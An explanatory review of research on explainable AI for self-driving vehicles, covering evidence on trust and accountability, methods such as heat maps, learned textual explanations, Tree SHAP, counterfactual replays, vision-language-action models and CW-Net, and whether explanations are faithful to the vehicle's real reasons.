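# Explainable AI for self-driving vehicles: the evidence on trust, fault-finding and accountability

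## What explanations for self-driving vehicles are, and what they are said to achieve

Explainable AI for self-driving vehicles is a field of research that tries to make a vehicle's driving decisions understandable to its drivers and passengers, the engineers who build it, the officials who approve it and the people who investigate its crashes. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as any understandable information, in text, speech or pictures, that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an event. Advocates expect such explanations to make people trust the vehicle, help engineers find its faults, and make it possible to hold somebody to account when it does harm.

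When a cyclist ahead of a driverless car stops, the car can brake and tell its passengers, "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) played announcements like this one to 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator at the University of Oxford.

Those seven words are probably enough for a passenger, who learns from them that the car has detected what is in front of it and has not broken down. A curious passenger might also ask what the car would do in a different situation. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises what different groups need according to IEEE P7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems. It lists answers to both "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?" among the needs of end users.

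An engineer would want to know which part of the software stopped the car, as a case from road testing shows. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a method that researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built to translate the workings of a learned driving planner into concepts such as "close to cyclist". *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) reports a set of tests in which the car reliably stopped for a cyclist while CW-Net gave its "bike" concept a probability below 1%. Later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had picked paths that would have hit this one. A built-in set of rules overruled the planner and stopped the car. The explanation "Stopping because cyclist stopped on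 my lane" would have described the car's behaviour accurately but hidden the planner's dangerous fault.

The crash investigator needs even more information. Omeiza and colleagues use the "Molly problem", a hypothetical case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. They want the vehicle to record how its sensors represented Molly, where and when, how confident the software was in detecting and tracking her, which plans it considered, and what risk it assigned to each. The cabin announcement contains almost none of this. It would also be poor evidence, because in the Oxford simulator a separate explainer program wrote the sentences and the researchers then adjusted some of the wording and timing.

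### From the sensors to the brakes

How much an engineer or investigator can find out about why a vehicle acted as it did depends on how the vehicle turns sensor readings into actions such as braking. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects, including a cyclist in this example. Localisation works out where the car is. Planning chooses a route and a manoeuvre, here stopping behind the cyclist, and control works the brakes. In a modular system, each stage is a separate piece of software that passes its result to the next, so an engineer can check whether the message from perception to planning included the cyclist.

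An end-to-end system replaces most of these modules with one learned network that takes in sensor data and puts out a path or driving commands. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the industry's interest to two advantages. Errors accumulate as they pass through a modular system, whereas all the stages of a single network can be adjusted for the final task of driving. A single network also computes more efficiently. The drawback is that there are no messages between modules to inspect. The network's layers pass long lists of numbers to each other, and plain end-to-end training does not ensure that any of those numbers represents, for example, a cyclist.

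The contrast is one of degree, because a module can itself be an opaque neural network. The Motional planner was a learned component inside a larger system. The separation between modules helped the researchers narrow their search, by showing that perception had detected the cyclist, the planner had not used that detection, and the rules had intervened.

Some recent end-to-end designs, called driving vision-language-action models, take in camera images and write text about the scene while they plan a path. One open example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, joins a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to a 2-billion-parameter part that generates the path. It produces a chain of reasoning and a plain-language account of the decision, and companies may now use it commercially, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*. The paper on an earlier model,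 *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), sets the goal that the written reasoning should link evidence in the scene to a driving decision, and that this decision should directly shape the path. Unless a model meets that goal, its text only comments on the driving and plays no part in producing it.

### Drivers who can take over and passengers who cannot

How a person can use an explanation depends on their role in the car. Engineers describe that role with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, but the driver must supervise it throughout. At Level 3 the driver may do other things while the car drives within its set conditions, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped district of a city, and a Level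 5 car would need none anywhere.

At Level 3, taking in an explanation uses time the driver needs for taking over. A takeover usually lasts a few seconds, as Atakishiyev and colleagues note, and in that time the driver has to notice the request, take the wheel and pedals, and respond correctly to the traffic. A passenger at Level 4 has no such task. An explanation can at most change how they feel during the ride, whether they ride again, or perhaps whether they press a stop button if the car has one.

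In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues rate the need for explanations as low at Levels 0 to 2 and high from Level 3 up, because more automated systems are more complex. That ranking looks doubtful given what the person has to do. The Level 2 driver is the one who must catch the car's errors unprompted, and so has the most immediate use for a warning that the planner is not taking cyclists into account.

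### Trust, reliance and accountability

Researchers mostly follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude: the expectation that an automated system will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether someone gets in the car, lets it drive or takes the wheel. Someone can distrust a robotaxi and still ride in it because the last bus has gone. The literature does not always separate the two. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), for example, begin their account of trust in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* by listing reliance, confidence and belief together.

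Calibrated trust is high where the vehicle performs well and low where it performs badly. Poorly calibrated trust leads people to use a system beyond its abilities or leave a good one switched off. An explanation sometimes has to lower trust to calibrate it. In the Motional tests, the safety driver watched the car repeatedly stop for cyclists, saw the low "bike" reading, and began switching on self-driving at slower speeds. On a questionnaire that treated higher trust as success, this justified drop in trust would have counted as a failure.

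Explanations are only one of many influences on trust. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues include personality, culture, earlier experience, traffic conditions and news reports of crashes among the others, and they caution that explanations alone cannot address all of them.

Accountability means that an identifiable party can be made to answer for the vehicle's conduct and bear the consequences. In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues follow the political scientist Richard Mulgan in describing it as an exchange in which one side seeks answers and a remedy, and the other responds and, where necessary, accepts responsibility. They cast the vehicle as the side that responds. A vehicle can supply information, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a company or a person must still take responsibility for it. A company can do that without any explanation of the vehicle's conduct. Atakishiyev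 and colleagues report, for example, that Mercedes-Benz announced it would take legal responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving systems.

### What the surveys claim, and what they cite for it

Trust is the benefit with the most evidence. A survey by Omeiza and colleagues cites three user experiments as support, by Koo and colleagues, Ha and colleagues, and their own group. Ha and colleagues, for example, used simulated rides in four situations of differing risk to compare a simple explanation with one that attributes the car's action to a cause. The survey also reports a simulated-driving experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which explanations did not change the user experience.

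Atakishiyev and colleagues offer weaker evidence. To support the claim that explanations raise trust, they cite an experiment by Holliday and colleagues on users' trust in "a system", but do not say whether that system was a vehicle. They also claim that designing around users' needs makes people accept the technology, citing simulator work by Schneider and colleagues on feedback through several senses. They describe the result as positive, but such feedback need not explain anything.

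In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 papers, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) make the more careful claim that explanations could help users calibrate their trust, which is a different goal from increasing it. However, the conference paper they cite for this claim, on adding virtual agents to explainable AI, has "increasing user-trust" in its title.

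The surveys offer far more argument than test evidence that explanations help developers find faults. Omeiza and colleagues reason that explanations of a car's estimated position would help developers correct position errors, but cite no experiment in which developers did so. Atakishiyev and colleagues call VisualBackProp, a method that highlights the image pixels behind a network's output, a useful debugging tool. The evidence for it is a demonstration on recorded driving data, which offers some support but doesn't compare engineers with and without the tool. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite a general survey of explainable AI for the same benefit. In 2024, Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations in end-to-end driving.

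The claim that explanations improve accountability rests almost entirely on argument. The Molly case is hypothetical. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite a law review article for the idea that explanations would allow a more accurate assessment of liability. In their 2021 survey, Atakishiyev and colleagues present accountability as following from trust in the car's decisions, which seems backwards, since people demand an account most insistently from those they do not trust. The closest thing to a test is a user study by Omeiza's group, but it measured *perceived* accountability, and nobody in it had to answer for a crash.

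Kuznietsov and colleagues also sort the technical work into five uses of explainable AI. The table's last column gives the number of papers that their summary tables list as including a user study.

| Use | How it works | What it offers, according to the review | User studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving algorithm is itself readable, for example a decision tree | Formal safety checks; explanations in familiar terms | 3 |
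| Surrogate models | A readable model imitates an opaque one | Analysis of perception errors; plain-language explanations | 4 |
| Monitoring | A readable model checks the opaque one's output during driving | Detection of unsafe actions | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanations | The driving model gives off extra information, such as a heat map of the image | Cheap clues, usually too few to improve safety or trustworthiness | 0 |
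| Safety validation | A readable algorithm makes simulated road users behave dangerously | Failure cases to study before release | No table |

One of the zeros is slightly too low, because the review's text describes a human evaluation, by Zhang and colleagues, of explanations in the auxiliary group. Even so, the count is low for work that the reviewers selected for its concern with safety or trust, and they complain that very few methods are tested with actual users. The proportion is even lower across explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers through keywords and identified a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Its filter looked for terms that suggest human involvement, so it will have missed some, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that human studies are rare.

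In its conclusion, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits these newer driving models with clear advantages in interpretability and human interaction, but also calls for more rigorous testing with people.

### The steps between an explanation and a benefit

An explanation has to pass through five steps before it does any good:

1. The vehicle, or software alongside it, produces the explanation.
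2. The explanation is faithful: it reports what actually produced the decision.
3. The person understands it.
4. The person acts differently because of it.
5. The different action leads to a better outcome.

For a Level 3 driver, the fourth step might be taking the wheel sooner and the fifth an avoided collision. For an engineer, they are a repair to the planner and a car that no longer steers toward cyclists. For an investigator, they are a correct finding about the cause and a company or person being held responsible. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. If each step worked 80% of the time once the previous one had worked (an invented figure), all five would succeed about a third of the time.

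Most studies test only one or two steps, and the rest must be inferred. The CW-Net research went further. Zewe reports that the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately, which is the third step, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results. The driver who slowed down near cyclists is an example of the fourth step. The fifth would be fewer collisions, which a handful of track tests cannot show.

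Some benefits can appear even when a step is missing, which complicates the evidence on trust. A false or empty explanation may still reassure a passenger. Omeiza and colleagues mention earlier findings that even placebo explanations, which convey no helpful information, have positive effects on people. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that an explanation may be plausible (it sounds right) without being faithful, and so lead people to rely on the car too much or too little. A rise in trust therefore does not show that the second step held. Calibrated trust is much harder to get from an unfaithful explanation, because it requires the person to learn where the car is weak.

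### How to read the experiments

The Oxford study is fairly typical of the research on passengers. It used a within-subject design, in which every participant tries every version. Each of the 39 people took two simulated rides of roughly four to five minutes, one with specific announcements ("cyclist", "red light") and one with vague ones ("vehicle", "traffic sign"). Comparing people with themselves cancels out the differences between nervous and relaxed passengers, but the first ride can affect responses to the second, so the researchers varied the order. A between-subject design, in which each person sees only one version, avoids this problem but needs more people to detect the same effect. A follow-up, *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), varied the rate of perception errors as well as the level of detail, so it can test whether detail helps only when the car makes few such errors.

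A study's conclusions about an explanation depend on what the researchers compare it with. Omeiza and colleagues wanted to compare two kinds of explanation, so they included no silent ride. Their data can therefore show whether specific announcements beat vague ones, but not whether either beats saying nothing. When the difference between two versions is not statistically significant, chance could account for it, but that does not prove the versions equal.

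Study settings limit what researchers can learn about people's reactions. Participants in a simulator know that no collision will hurt them. Online studies recruit hundreds of participants cheaply, but these participants typically watch clips or read descriptions of a drive, so they do not feel the car brake either. Most studies measure the result by questionnaire. In Oxford, participants rated statements about safety and anxiety on seven-point scales, along with the statement that they had "the feeling to take over control". They could not take over, because the simulated car was at Level 4 and the researchers wanted everyone to have the same ride. Their ratings show how much they wanted to take over, which may or may not predict whether they would do so if they could. Trust also changes with experience, both within a ride and over weeks of riding, so Omeiza and colleagues call in their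 survey for experiments that follow people over time in real traffic.

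## How a vehicle's explanations are produced

When a car stops behind a cyclist, software can explain the stop by colouring the part of the camera image that affected the decision, writing a sentence like one a human observer would write, or tracing the rule or decision tree that led to the stop. It can also re-run the last few seconds as if the cyclist had kept riding. These methods need different inputs and fail in different ways. Some newer systems build the explanation into the driving software. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write text as they plan a path, and CW-Net makes a planner rank its possible paths using a short list of named concepts.

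### Heat maps over the camera image

To make a heat map, software scores each region of a camera image for its influence on the driving network's output and displays the scores as colours. Researchers obtain these scores from attention layers, from gradients, or by covering parts of the image.

An attention layer is part of the driving network itself. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from a single forward-facing camera. Its first layers turned each picture into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell. The attention layer gave each cell a weight, with the 200 weights adding up to one, and multiplied the cell's numbers by that weight before the later layers computed the steering. A cell with a weight near zero can hardly affect the steering, so the weights also show which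 parts of the picture might have mattered.

A high weight does not prove that a cell affected the steering prediction. Kim and Canny's attention layer gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, but later layers could ignore them. The researchers therefore grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blanked out each blob in turn and ran the network again. If the steering prediction got no worse, they deleted the blob from the map. They deleted 62% of the blobs on one set of driving videos and 58% on another, so most of the areas highlighted on the unfiltered map were misleading.

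Gradient methods also work on networks without an attention layer. One of them, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture, such as an all-black one, and blends in the real picture in small steps. At each step it calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, and it adds up the results. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies this method to the path that a driving model plans from seven cameras. During a left turn in daylight, the resulting maps of important pixels highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. This is reassuring, but it comes from one of two scenes the researchers chose as representative. A map can also match a human's idea of what matters without correctly showing what the network relied on.

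Covering parts of the picture tests influence more directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the images from six cameras into small patches and look for a set of patches, $S$, that passes two tests. If the planner receives only $S$, with everything else blanked out, its path should stay almost the same. If it receives everything except $S$, its path should change a lot. They combine the tests in one score:

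$$F(S) = -\lambda_1 \lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert + \lambda_2 \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original path, $V$ is the set of all patches, and $\hat{y}(S)$ is the path the planner produces from $S$ alone. The double bars denote the distance between two paths, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each test counts. Both tests are needed because a set that passes only the first may contain a lot of redundant background, while removing a set that passes only the second may change the path merely by damaging the picture. Trying every combination of patches would take far too long, so the software ranks large groups of patches first and then the patches within each group.

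Yang and colleagues also used these maps to predict automatically which planned paths would hit an obstacle in recorded traffic. Their measure was based on how concentrated each map was, both within and across the cameras. Given one colliding path and one safe path, it rated the colliding one as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% to 64% for measures based on the number and layout of objects in the scene. A weakness of the method is that a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the planner's training data, so some of the change in its path may be caused by the blanks themselves.

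Even an accurate heat map leaves out a lot. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) objects that it shows developers which features matter but not why. A bright patch over a cyclist could mean that the planner is stopping for the cyclist, preparing to overtake, or mistaking the cyclist for a signpost. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) adds that several factors usually influence a driving decision, but saliency maps, a common kind of heat map, highlight only the most prominent. Passengers also have little use for a picture they must replay and interpret, which is one reason researchers turned to explanations in sentences.

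### Sentences learned from human-written reasons

Researchers need examples to teach a network to write reasons. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, collected them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited people who knew US driving rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors while watching dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, which they could pause and rewind. The annotators described what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation or BDD-X, contains 6,984 videos, 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 annotated actions. Researchers still use it, and *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for the field.

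Kim and colleagues trained a two-part system on BDD-X. A controller took the latest four video frames and the car's current motion, computed an acceleration and a change of course, and produced an attention map. A sentence generator took image features and the controller's acceleration and change of course, and wrote a description and a reason word by word, imitating the annotators.

The researchers built three versions of the generator. The strongly aligned version used the controller's attention map. The weakly aligned version made its own map but was penalized in training when that map differed from the controller's. The unconstrained version was trained without either constraint. In one example, the controller's attention was on the car ahead. The aligned versions produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unconstrained one produced "because it's turning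 to the right".

The generator learned from explanations written by annotators, who watched a video after the event and inferred why a stranger had braked or turned. It writes similar inferences about a neural network, which may brake for different reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' explanations are post-hoc rationalizations and that no human could supply the controller's true reasons. Aligning the generator's attention maps with the controller's brings the generated explanations closer to those reasons, because the generator then draws on the same parts of the picture as the controller. The explanations still cannot influence the driving, because the researchers trained and froze the controller before they trained the generator.

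Their tests also rewarded plausibility, because the three judges could tell whether a reason suited the scene but not whether it was the controller's. The judges rated the reasons for 250 stretches of video, and at least two of the three accepted 66.0% of those from the weakly aligned version, 64.0% from the unconstrained version and 62.4% from the strongly aligned one. The weakly aligned version led the unconstrained one by about five stretches of video.

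Automatic scores have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues took 165 clips for which two annotators had described the action in identical words, and compared the annotators' reasons using CIDEr, a measure of shared wording. Reasons for the same clip scored 201, while reasons taken from different videos with the same action scored 137. A generator can therefore get much of the achievable score by learning which reasons usually go with stopping, without identifying what made this car stop.

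Later researchers have tried to improve both the examples and the generator. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduces SAX, a dataset of 9.5 hours of London driving in which the drivers explained their actions aloud as they drove, so the explanations no longer come from a stranger after the event. However, they use only 34 different words, compared with 1,668 for the reasons in BDD-X, and they still describe a human driver's decisions.

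In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) use a fixed list of reasons instead of free text. Their network chooses from four actions and 21 reasons, and it uses the probabilities of the actions to help select the reasons. They also propose a score that gives credit only when the action and the reason are both correct. The score permits 33 pairs, which exclude, for example, "turn left" because the car in front is turning right. A fixed list prevents some nonsensical explanations, but it leaves out some real situations, such as a police officer waving the car through. Information flows only from the action to the reason, so the reason cannot have produced the action.

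### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the scene that ends in an action, and a person can read the route through it. Omeiza's group used one to produce the cabin announcements that passengers heard in the Oxford simulator. The algorithm in *A Transparency Paradox* starts from a list of facts about the car's surroundings and a model made of many trees, which the group had trained on annotated data from an automated vehicle. It then works as follows:

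1. Select one representative tree from the model.
2. Use the tree to predict the car's action, for example "stop".
3. Compare the prediction with the action recorded by CARLA, the driving simulator.
4. If they match, trace the path of questions and answers that led to the prediction.
5. Score each feature on that path with Tree SHAP, a method of dividing the credit for a prediction.
6. Keep the features whose score reaches a set threshold.
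7. Merge overlapping conditions, so that "less than 20 metres away" and "less than 12 metres away" become the second one alone.
8. Fill in a sentence template with the car's action, the other road user, what that road user is doing, and where: "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."
9. If the prediction in step 3 was wrong, skip steps 4 to 8 and fill in the template using fixed rules and the simulator's own record of the scene.

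Tree SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share out a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features of the scene and the payoff is the prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when it has only the features in a group $S$, $F$ for the set of all features, and $N$ for their number. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

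The method adds feature $i$ to every possible group of the other features, measures how much the output changes each time, and averages the changes so that each group size counts equally.

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and the traffic light is red. In this invented example, the tree model gives "stop" a probability of 0.2 with neither feature, 0.7 with only the pedestrian, 0.8 with only the red light, and 0.9 with both. Adding the pedestrian raises the probability by 0.5 if it is added first (from 0.2 to 0.7), but by only 0.1 if it is added after the light (from 0.8 to 0.9). The pedestrian's share is the average of these two increases, 0.3. The light adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

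The threshold in step 6 can change the explanation. At 0.35, the car would announce that it was stopping for the red light and leave out the pedestrian, while at 0.25 it would mention both. If the pedestrian were absent and the light still red, the probability of stopping would fall by only 0.1. The pedestrian's Shapley value is higher, at 0.3, because it also counts the pedestrian's effect in an imagined scene without the light.

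A more basic limit is that this tree predicts the car's actions but does not control them, so Tree SHAP explains only the prediction. The check in step 3 confirms that the predicted action matches the car's, but the tree might predict a stop because of the light while the car stops for the pedestrian. An explanation from a tree or rule is much safer to rely on when that tree or rule controls the vehicle. For example, when the emergency system braked Motional's car for the cyclist, the rule that triggered the brake was the reason for the stop.

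Step 9 would also be hard to do on a real road. A real car can compare the tree's prediction with its own commands, but it has no perfect record of its surroundings to fall back on. It would have to fill in the template from its perception software's output, including any mistakes.

### Replaying the scene with something changed

A counterfactual explanation describes how a change in the input would have changed the result, for example that the car would have driven on if the cyclist had not stopped. Yang and colleagues' blanking tests apply this idea to patches of an image. A simulator can instead change how a road user behaves and let the traffic develop from there.

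*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CEMA, short for Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems. CEMA needs a record of the scene, a question such as "Why did you stop?", and a probabilistic model that can simulate how the scene might continue from a given moment. It goes back to a point before the action, simulates many alternative continuations, and checks whether the car still takes the action in each one. It then identifies the factors that best distinguish the simulations with the action from those without it, and puts the strongest ones into a sentence. It can look for causes in the behaviour of other road users and in the possible benefits of the action, such as a shorter journey or a lower risk of collision.

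In 100 hypothetical replays of the cyclist scene, the cyclist stops in 50, and the car stops in 45 of those. In the other 50, the cyclist rides on, and the car stops in only 5. A parked van is present in half of the replays of each kind, but the car stops equally often with and without it. The explanation for the car's stop is therefore the cyclist's stop, and the van is left out. The same replays can be used to tell a passenger what the car would have done if the cyclist had kept going, but a heat map or a BDD-X-style sentence cannot.

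The accuracy of CEMA's answers depends on the simulation. If the simulated cyclists never wobble or brake late, CEMA's estimate of how often the car responds to such behaviour will be wrong. CEMA also cannot identify a cause that the simulator leaves out, such as glare from a low sun. The method has to run the car's planner many times, which is fairly easy if the planner takes in a list of objects, since the software can edit the list. An end-to-end model takes in camera images, so for each replay the simulator must also produce images realistic enough for the model to respond as it would to real ones. These demands matter less to engineers working after a test drive, and some researchers have built related causal methods specifically for finding faults.

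### Driving models that write a rationale and plan a path

A driving vision-language-action model first turns camera images into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The language model may also receive the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and it writes a rationale one word or word fragment at a time. Then either the same language model generates the car's path as a series of coordinates, or a separate component generates it using the language model's internal numbers.

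The Alpamayo family has a separate path generator. In *Alpamayo-R1*, it is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a drivable path. NVIDIA's researchers first trained Alpamayo-R1 on rationales tied to particular driving decisions, produced partly by automatic labelling and partly with human help. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score, to reward rationales that agreed with the path. This goes well beyond BDD-X, where nothing in the training made the driving agree with the sentence. But the text and path may agree either because the text shapes the path or because the same internal numbers produce both.

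In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) write that the core risk of models that describe the scene before acting is that the text may look like reasoning even though a separate planner produced the action. Other models write their text in stages, from perception to prediction to planning, or draft a rationale and then criticise and revise it. Such text follows the order of a decision more closely, but readers still cannot tell from the text alone whether the vehicle's path depended on it. To find out, researchers have to change the rationale and see whether the path changes too.

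Language is also poorly suited to describing driving. Tang and colleagues give the example of a trash bin and a stalled car, which are far apart in meaning but call for the same manoeuvre. The reverse problem is more dangerous, because "pedestrian on the right" can be correct even when the model has placed the pedestrian a metre from where they are standing.

Writing out reasoning also takes time, which gives developers a reason to reduce it. The survey describes OneVL, a model that replaces the written rationale with numbers held in a few internal positions. OneVL scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote out its reasoning. AdaThinkDrive, another model in the survey, decides scene by scene whether to write any reasoning. Some developers use rationales in training and then teach the model to drive without writing them.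 If these designs become common, vehicles may have no written rationale for much of their driving, or may have to generate one afterwards, with all the problems of the BDD-X approach.

### CW-Net: a planner that works through named concepts

The MIT and Motional researchers rebuilt the last stage of an existing planner. The planner receives a list of objects from the perception software. For each decision, it considers 146 candidate paths and turns each one into a list of numbers that describes the path in its surroundings. In the original version, a final layer trained on 80 hours of expert driving used these numbers to score how closely each path resembled human driving. The planner chose the path with the highest score.

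*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, the primary paper on CW-Net, describes how the researchers replaced that final layer with two new ones. The first converts each path's numbers into scores for eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second ranks the paths using only these scores. The researchers trained the new layers both to match human-readable labels on the training scenes and to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. CW-Net's results on a standard driving benchmark differed from the original's by less than 1%. A dashboard showed the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages.

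The last layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores determine the path. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* calls this causal faithfulness, and neither a heat map nor a sentence generator guarantees it. It is less clear that each score measures the concept it is named after. In tests on scenes held back from training, the concept layer had an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23%, meaning it caught most instances of a concept but was usually wrong when it reported one. Yet the last layer could use these rough scores to rank 146 paths about as well as before. It may be using small differences in the scores that carry information unrelated to the labels on the dashboard.

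The researchers reply that a badly classified concept can be useful because it may reveal something the planner never learned. The low "bike" reading in the cyclist tests supports this, since it pointed to a real gap in the planner.

In another case on the private track, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the cause. But the display showed "close to another vehicle." When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the reading dropped and the car drove on. However, the researchers used a simpler version here, in which the concept layer ran alongside the original final layer and had no effect on the path, so the explanation was not guaranteed to be faithful.

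In the other case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. The display gave the team a reason to run a counterfactual test on a real road surface. They removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.

According to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. This suits a test of explanations because such a planner produces more surprises to explain, but the benefit of explanations could be smaller with a better planner.

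The researchers then tested the display on nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants watched recordings of the three track cases, chose between possible causes and predicted what the car would do if something changed. They then watched again with the concepts displayed. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public improved their beliefs about the cause, either by changing to the correct answer or by adjusting their confidence in the right direction. Everyone saw each recording twice, so the second viewing alone may have helped a little.

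A larger study avoided that problem by comparing separate groups. Of the 99 participants who passed attention checks, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. In surprising situations, the concept group gave better answers about what the planner was taking into account (by 1.29 standard deviations), why the car acted as it did (1.00) and what it would do if circumstances changed (0.61). The improvement was smallest for prediction, which is probably what a supervising driver needs most.

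In unsurprising situations, the groups did not differ significantly. The concept group's answers about why the car was behaving as it did were about half a standard deviation worse, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The display may therefore confuse people when the car is driving normally.

The study's Las Vegas recordings were made on public roads, where a human drove the car for safety reasons while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked out moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's strange behaviour on the track. The track recordings directly support Zewe's claim about better predictions, but the Las Vegas ones support it only by analogy, because the planner was not controlling the car.

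None of the online participants had to drive. On their project page, the researchers call the system a proof of concept and note that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. A Level 3 driver with a few seconds to take over does not have that time, so CW-Net currently looks most useful to engineers and to test drivers, who can repeat the same manoeuvre.

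| Family | Who can use it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Engineers | Why a region mattered, or what the network took it to be |
| Sentences learned from human reasons | Passengers | Whether the stated reason was the controller's |
| Decision trees and rules | Passengers; also engineers and investigators if the tree or rule controls the car | How a separate driving network reached the same action |
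| Simulated counterfactuals | Passengers with "what if" questions; engineers and investigators who have the recording and the planner | Causes that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Driving vision-language-action models | Passengers; engineers, as a source of leads to check | Whether the text shaped the path |
| Concept layers such as CW-Net | Test drivers and engineers | Causes outside the list of concepts, or braking by a separate safety system |

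## Whether the explanation gives the real reason

Suppose a car slows before a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and its screen reads "Slowing for the pedestrian." If the car would have slowed just as much with no pedestrian there, because the van ahead was braking, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. It fits the scene, so nobody in the car could tell that it is wrong. An engineer could check with a counterfactual test, by removing the pedestrian from the recording and rerunning the software to see whether the car still slows.

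The sentence may reassure a passenger whether or not it gives the real reason, as even placebo explanations can, but an engineer needs the real reason to find faults. An engineer who believes the sentence will conclude that the car gives way to pedestrians, and won't fix a planner that may not slow for the next pedestrian when there is no van in front. If the car then hits somebody, the investigator will have a log full of sentences about slowing for pedestrians, and might look for a broken sensor or blame the pedestrian. The company responsible for the planner would then not have to answer for the crash.

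### Heat maps that survive a scrambled network

Researchers found this problem in heat maps well before driving models generated sentences. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that because a network's weights store everything it has learned, replacing them with random numbers should greatly change a map of what the network relies on. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

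Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were scrambled. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. Such a map will outline a cyclist even if the network has learned nothing about cyclists.

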